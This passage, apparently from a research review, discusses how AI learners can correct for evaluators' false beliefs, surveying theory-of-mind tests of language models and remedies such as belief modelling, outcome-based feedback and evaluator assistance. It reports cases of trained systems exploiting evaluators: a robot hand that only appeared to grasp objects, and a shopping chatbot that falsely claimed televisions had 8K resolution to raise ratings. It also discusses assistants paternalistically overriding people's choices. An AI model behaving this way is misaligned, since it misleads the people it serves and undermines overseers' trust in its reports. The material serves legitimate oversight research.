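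Ying and colleagues chose LaBToM's probability thresholds to fit the ratings, which helps its score, but they report that it still beat the alternatives with deliberately unfavourable settings. A more serious limitation is that LaBToM checks every combination of goals, beliefs and box contents it allows for. This works with three boxes but quickly becomes impractical in larger problems, so it remains unclear how people make these judgements so easily.

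### Crediting others with one's own knowledge

People also tend to assume that others know what they themselves know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. For example, someone who has read about café A's new opening hours may forget that the walker hasn't. Textbook IRL has the same mistake built in.

People make some mistakes even with simple stories. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 613 people who each read a short passage in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, while the first is either present or absent. The readers then completed a sentence about where the first character thinks the object is or looks for it. About 83% answered correctly. The other 17% can't all be attributed to the curse of knowledge, since some people may have read carelessly, and the figure includes passages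 in which the first character saw the move.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*, argue that human biases can be useful in social life because they build trust and save effort. They ask whether machines need such biases too. A learner that infers values should not assume that others know what it knows, because that would reintroduce the café error, but it does need to know that people have this bias. An evaluator who already knows the answer to a question may overestimate how clear an AI's explanation would be to someone who doesn't, and a learner that takes the rating at face value will reward explanations that only experts can follow.

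### Stating a belief and predicting an action

Some researchers have proposed using a large AI model to represent what evaluators believe. Whether a language model is suited to this depends on which of three abilities it has. The table illustrates them with the walker who wrongly thinks café A is closed.

| Ability | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a belief | Does the walker think A is open? | No |
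| Predicting an action | Where will the walker go for coffee? | Café B |
| Inferring a value | The walker went to B. Which café does the walker prefer? | The visit doesn't show this |

A model could answer the first two questions correctly and still answer "café B" to the third. The first two only require reasoning from what the walker knows to what the walker does. For the third, the model has to reason back from the action to the preference and notice that the walker would have done the same thing with the opposite preference.

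Trott and colleagues tested the first two abilities in 41 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. Their February 2026 paper compares the probabilities each model gave to the object's old and new locations at the end of the passage. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best, versions of OLMo 2 13B, were right 74.5% of the time. The average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models tended to do better.

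Some passages ended by stating a belief ("John thinks the book is in the ...") and others by describing an action ("John looks for the book in the ..."). Both people and models were more inclined to attribute a false belief to the character when the sentence contained a word like "thinks". The word may be a hint, since writers often use it when someone is wrong. This effect was about as large in people as in some of the models, so people could in principle learn it from patterns in language. The effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any of the models, so patterns in language don't seem to fully explain that effect.

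### Changing the story

A model can also pass a familiar test because it has seen similar ones in its training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews tests designed to check for this. In a standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. In 2023, Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which passed the original version, often still answered that the person expected chocolate.

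In 2025, Pi and colleagues traced many such errors to missing knowledge about the world. The models could represent a false belief but didn't infer that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. This helps locate the problem in the first step, inferring what someone believes from what they can see. The result would be just as bad for a learner, because a model that doesn't infer that the woman outside café A can see the empty parking space will misinterpret her detour, however well it reasons about beliefs.

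### Beliefs that change

To interpret an action, a learner needs to know what the person believed at the time. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (March 2026), Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez tested whether language models can keep track of this. In one of their conversations, Alex tries to book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The models answered multiple-choice questions about what Alex believed before and after finding out. Random guessing would score 25%.

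| Model | Correct about the belief after the change | Correct about the belief before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.5% | 27.6% |
| Mistral Large | 65.7% | 40.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 64.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.0% | 15.6% |

The two smallest models did worse than guessing on questions about the earlier belief. They were probably choosing the newer belief, which is one of the wrong answers in the Alex example. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to effects in human memory, where new information makes older information harder to recall. They didn't test people on the same questions, so it isn't clear how far the models fall short of humans. Language models wrote the conversations and checked the answers, which may have introduced some errors.

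A learner that lost track of Alex's earlier belief might conclude from the first request that Alex likes to push for exceptions, when Alex just wanted dinner.

### Right answers from wrong beliefs

A model may also answer questions about a story correctly while misrepresenting what the characters know. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, May 2026) asked models to list what every character in a story believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the stories correctly. Its lists scored 61.6 out of 100, the highest of any model, on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect beliefs. In some cases, a model answered every question about a story correctly but still showed the curse of knowledge, listing a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was away.

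The models were better at extracting facts from a story than at working out who believed them. When Bawatneh and colleagues gave the models the beliefs and asked whether each was private, shared or public, accuracy ranged from 56% for Llama 3.1 8B to 75% for Mistral Small 24B, with GPT-5 at 67%.

The score of 61.6 is uncertain because it depends on other models' judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 decided which beliefs matched. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead, the scores of the models being compared rose by 14 to 19 points, though their ranking hardly changed. The size of the gap between ordinary questions and lists is therefore hard to interpret, and the examples of right answers alongside wrong beliefs are more informative.

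Predicting what someone will do in a game is a more demanding test, because the other player responds. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests run between August and October 2025. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The participant plays the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tries to anticipate their choices.

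GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points per round, which wasn't detectably different from what the 67 human players earned. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, significantly less than people did, but it earned 27.8 when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice first. GPT-4.1 evidently had some ability to predict the other player but didn't use it without being told to. GPT-5 outperformed people in rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

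### From the belief to the value

None of these 2026 studies directly measures the third ability. Trott and colleagues asked about beliefs and actions. The rules of Sohail and colleagues' games specify what the players gain, so a model only has to work out how the opponent is thinking. The other two studies cover desires among other mental states, but their main scores don't isolate cases where a model has to allow for a false belief to infer what someone wants. The models they tested also came out in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

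Good scores on the first two abilities are encouraging, because a learner can't allow for a false belief that it hasn't noticed. But they don't show that a model would use the belief correctly when it infers a preference. A direct test could show a model the same walk twice and change only what the woman could see. The detour should raise the model's estimate of how much she likes the van's coffee if the parking space is out of her sight, but leave it unchanged if she can see that the space is empty.

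The maze experiment could be adapted to test this in language models. Ying and colleagues asked people to identify the player's likely goals as well as rate beliefs, so a model's answers could be compared with human ones. Some mazes would need to leave the goal undetermined. If one gem were always the right answer, the test couldn't show whether a model can identify cases where behaviour gives no evidence of what a person wants.

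## How can a learner correct for what a person did not know or could not do?

If a language model could reliably work out what someone believed, a learner could use those beliefs to reinterpret the person's feedback. Other remedies change what the person knows, what the learner asks, or what the learner does while it is unsure. The remedies have different requirements, and researchers have tested some more than others.

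| Remedy | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model the evaluator's beliefs | A good account of the evaluator's mistakes | Proofs and small invented examples |
| Show evaluators what the AI can do | Honest, typical examples that evaluators understand | Such examples can change people's answers, but their effect on a trained AI is unknown |
| Collect feedback after the outcome | An outcome that someone can observe or simulate | A study in which 200 people used the trained systems |
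| Choose better questions | Knowledge of where beliefs or attention distort the answers | Simulations and a user study |
| Help evaluators check | Help that still works when the AI is wrong | Two experiments with 298 people, with no overall gain |
| Consider several explanations and ask | A list that includes the right explanation | Mostly reasoning from simple cases |

### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

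The theory of partial observation that Lang and colleagues developed requires the learner to know what probability the evaluator gives to every possible course of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré assume instead that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a robot is holding a ball. The evaluator's rating and the true return are then

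rating = Σ b(f) · v(f)

true return = Σ x(f) · v(f)

Here v(f) is how much the evaluator values feature f, b(f) is the degree to which they believe f is present, and x(f) is the degree to which it is actually present. The learner uses the ratings and its model of b to work out v, then combines v with x to get the true return.

In OpenAI's robot hand example, evaluators approved of a hand that looked like it was holding an object but was only in front of it. Suppose holding the object is worth 10 to an evaluator, so they give such a video a 10. A standard learner infers that putting a hand in front of an object is worth 10. A learner that accounts for the evaluator's mistaken belief infers that holding the object is worth 10, and gives the video a return of 0 because the robot held nothing.

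A learner can correct for a problem that an evaluator misses in some cases if the evaluator notices it in others. Lang and Forré give the example of a security flaw in a computer program. In a version with invented numbers, working code is worth 5 and a flaw subtracts 8. An evaluator who overlooks the flaw rates the program 5. If the evaluator never notices flaws, the ratings don't show how much the evaluator minds them, and the learner could even infer that the evaluator likes them. But if the evaluator spots a flaw in a second working program, they rate it −3. The learner can then work out that a flaw is worth −8 and correct the first rating from 5 to −3.

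A learner is unlikely to know exactly which features an evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can replace the true model under two conditions. The broader model must cover the true one, meaning that it can reproduce both the evaluator's ratings and the true returns, whatever the evaluator's values are. It must also allow only one set of returns to fit the ratings.

Making the model broader helps with the first condition but can make the second harder to meet. In one example, the evaluator watches from below as a robot hand presses a button, and can't tell two mirror-image positions apart. If the model has a separate value for each position, the value of pressing the button could be 1 higher in one position and 1 lower in the other without changing any rating. The ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that mirror-image positions have the same value.

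Lang and Forré also make what they call a preliminary proposal for building a broad model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. The foundation model's internal activity would serve as the list of features. One copy would process everything the AI did. Another would process what the evaluator saw and, ideally, make the same mistakes about it as the evaluator. The learner would fit values to the evaluator's ratings using the second copy's features, then apply those values to the first copy's features.

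The hardest part is getting the second copy to share the evaluator's mistakes. Lang and Forré suggest telling it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They acknowledge that the instruction might change what a model writes but not how it represents the situation internally.

The proposal is simpler if the evaluator's only problem is missing information. The same model can then play both roles, as long as it sees only the evaluator's view while it learns from the ratings. This still wouldn't solve the problem of hidden error messages, where ambiguity remains even when the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré report no experiments, so it is unknown how well any version works.

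### Showing evaluators what the AI can do

If evaluators have accurate beliefs, the learner has fewer mistakes to model. Dandekar and colleagues showed in an experiment that a video can shift people's preferences. They recommend telling evaluators about an AI's known limits, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle. They add that this works only if evaluators can understand the information, which may take technical expertise.

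Dandekar and colleagues also suggest collecting feedback in rounds and showing evaluators examples of the AI's current behaviour before each one. This would keep evaluators' beliefs up to date as the AI improves. Developers could abuse the method by choosing examples that hide failures, so they recommend a representative sample. Current behaviour can still be a poor guide to what the AI will do after training, and those later abilities are what matter in their theory.

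A person who teaches an AI can also be wrong about what it has already learned. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people taught a rule to a virtual learner by placing cards in bins. The learner tried to detect their false beliefs about what it knew and adjusted its feedback to correct those beliefs. Teachers made fewer attempts to end the lesson early, but the difference was marginally significant.

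### Judging advice after the outcome

Some mistakes only become clear later, for instance when someone buys a television on a chatbot's advice and finds that it lacks the feature they wanted. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers who couldn't see the products' details. Buying nothing was worth 0 to a customer, buying a product that didn't meet their requirement was worth −1, and buying a suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

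A language model played the customers during training. When it rated the chatbot right after each conversation, satisfaction rose while the true value of customers' decisions fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed two options had it, although neither did.

Liang and colleagues instead simulate what happens after the customer decides, and collect the rating only then. The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. A chatbot can raise the customer's expectations, and so its immediate rating, by exaggerating a product's features, but this doesn't change whether the simulated product has them.

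The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way. Participants received a shopping requirement, talked to the chatbot, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
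| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference. The study provides better evidence than most remedies have, because it shows that changing when feedback is collected led real people to make better decisions. However, the training feedback came from a language model, and the researchers assigned simple requirements. The results of career advice would be much harder to simulate. Also, people who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect a suitable product they had wrongly turned down.

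### Comparisons in which beliefs cancel out

A learner can also choose comparisons that are less affected by what the person expects to happen next. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, the score a person gives a clip is

score = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

The sum adds up the rewards in the clip, and V(s_T) is the value the person expects from the final situation s_T onwards. If two clips end in the same situation, V is the same for both and cancels out of the difference between their scores. Suppose a robot collects a coin worth 1 in one clip and nothing in the other, and both clips end on the same square. The scores differ by 1 whether the person thinks that square is worth 3 or 30.

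Marklund and Van Roy tested the model with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two people made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both.

When the two clips in each comparison ended on different squares, the learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. It needed more comparisons when people's expectations about the future influenced their scores more, and fewer when both clips ended on the same square.

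The approach doesn't correct mistakes about what happened within a clip, such as thinking a grasp took place when it didn't. It also relies on people scoring clips as the model assumes. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people instead judge each action by how it compares with the best one available, as in the regret-based model, the learner generally recovers the right goals only when those people's beliefs about the environment are correct. This possibility is a serious concern because Knox and colleagues found that the regret-based model predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did.

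### Questions about what the person neglected

Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup level and away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close the robot gets to people. A standard learner may infer that the teacher doesn't mind how close it gets. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that asks about this instead.

The robot uses the variation in a person's demonstrations to judge which features they controlled well. A language model helps it identify features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-controlled features, assumes that the irrelevant ones are worth about zero, and relearns the neglected ones from scratch. It then picks the pairs of movements whose comparison it expects to learn the most from, and explains which features it is unsure about.

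In simulations, starting with these revised estimates improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method of choosing comparisons. The gains were largest when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the revised estimates and the explanations each significantly improved the inferred rewards, and they worked better together.

The method corrects for limited attention but not for false beliefs. A person who wrongly thinks the robot always stops before it touches anyone will still believe this when comparing two movements. Also, if the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot won't ask about it.

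A learner can also try to use a conversation to estimate hidden facts about a person, including their beliefs. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse how errors in a learner's estimates of hidden facts affect the rewards it infers. Collecting more comparisons reduces sampling error, but not the error caused by a fixed, inaccurate model of how those facts change. Their analysis is about the learner's mistakes, so it doesn't show how to interpret an evaluator's mistakes.

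### Helping evaluators check

Evaluators might make fewer mistakes if they had help checking an AI's answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple forms of help. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, which could lead them to trust it too readily.

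In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave an initial answer, discussed the question with a language model, and answered again. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers.

The model was right 75% of the time when asked directly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the discussion, so they would have done better to accept the model's answer every time. Those who had read both arguments reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from reading them. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, though this result is exploratory.

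In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had more time, answering 48 questions over several weeks with about 20 minutes of online research on each. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, and half also got a GPT-4-written list of points to research. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong.

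Some people in the first experiment caught the model's mistakes, often by getting it to contradict itself. A more consistent model would give them fewer chances to do this. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with a model had done better than either did alone. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

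Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested, and are weak evidence about the prospects for better oversight in general. The experiments show why researchers should compare a new method with simply trusting the AI, and report its results separately for cases where the AI is wrong.

### Asking when the explanations disagree

A learner can keep several explanations of someone's behaviour in mind and ask the person when those explanations recommend different actions. In the café example, an assistant has to book a table at A or B, and the wrong choice costs the walker 2. Suppose that answering a question costs them 0.2 in time and annoyance, and that they always answer correctly. If the assistant gives its preferred café a probability p of being right, it should ask when

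(1 − p) · 2 > 0.2

which means whenever p is below 90%. The learner that starts with an even chance that the walker thinks A is closed never becomes more than 64% sure, so it asks. The learner that assumes full knowledge is 88% sure after one visit to B and would also ask. After two visits it is 98% sure, so it stops asking and books B.

Asking is a safeguard only if the learner has considered the right explanation for the person's behavior. A designer could require the assistant to ask before any important decision, however confident it is, but too many questions would be a burden. The wording also matters. Someone who still thinks A is closed may say yes to "Shall I book B as usual?" Asking "A and B are both open. Which would you like?" corrects that belief and reveals the person's preference.

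### When the learner explains away a deliberate choice

A learner that allows for ignorance can also infer ignorance where there is none. Suppose a man knows that café A is open but goes to café B every day because of how A's owner treats the staff. Most people prefer A, so the learner starts with an 80% probability that he does too, and it is 99% sure that he thinks A is closed. After he has gone to B a hundred times, the learner still thinks there is an 80% chance that he prefers A. An assistant that acts on this estimate will book A, even though he has chosen B every day.

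The same mistake could affect many people at once. In the insurance study, a learner that attributed every choice of the comprehensive plan to confusion would override employees who understood the plans and were willing to pay for more protection.

The case for acting on informed preferences is that people often choose something only as a means to something else. A walker who wants good coffee and goes to B because they wrongly think A is closed would not want to act on that mistake. An assistant that books B for them follows their plan but fails to get them the good coffee they wanted.

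Correcting for a person's mistakes can turn into paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. The assistant decides which beliefs count as mistakes and what the person would want without them, and it may be wrong about both. In the hospital example, the doctors seemed to make errors only because the learner had no data on the patients' blood pressure. People may also value making their own decisions, even when someone else could make better ones. If an assistant treats every objection as evidence of ignorance, the person has no way to correct it.

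An assistant can often avoid this conflict by telling the person the missing fact and leaving the choice to them. This also tests whether the original choice was due to ignorance. If the man goes to B twice after the assistant tells him that A is open, a learner using the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1 raises its probability that he prefers B from 20% to 93%. Those two informed choices reveal more about his preference than a hundred visits that the learner attributes to a false belief. But the learner has to accept that he now knows A is open, rather than assume he misunderstood.

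Researchers could run the same test on a group by giving a randomly chosen half the relevant fact and the other half an irrelevant one, then letting everyone choose again. If 40% of the first half switched and 10% of the second half did, the relevant fact would account for the difference of 30 percentage points. In the final step of Liang and colleagues' shopping study, buyers similarly found out whether a product met their requirement and could return it, but no comparison group received irrelevant information.

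The fact must be true, and people must understand and believe it. It should also be worded neutrally, unlike the messages in the Elfie experiment. If the person may have lacked an option, the equivalent test is to provide it. If a commuter who takes the train starts driving when someone lends them a car, dislike of cars was probably not their reason for taking the train.

The test can't settle every dispute about paternalism. If Bob, the long-term smoker, knows all the risks and still wants a cigarette, his choice isn't due to ignorance. Whether an assistant should respect it depends on how much authority a person's present choices should have over their other wishes, and we can't determine that by learning more about what Bob knows.
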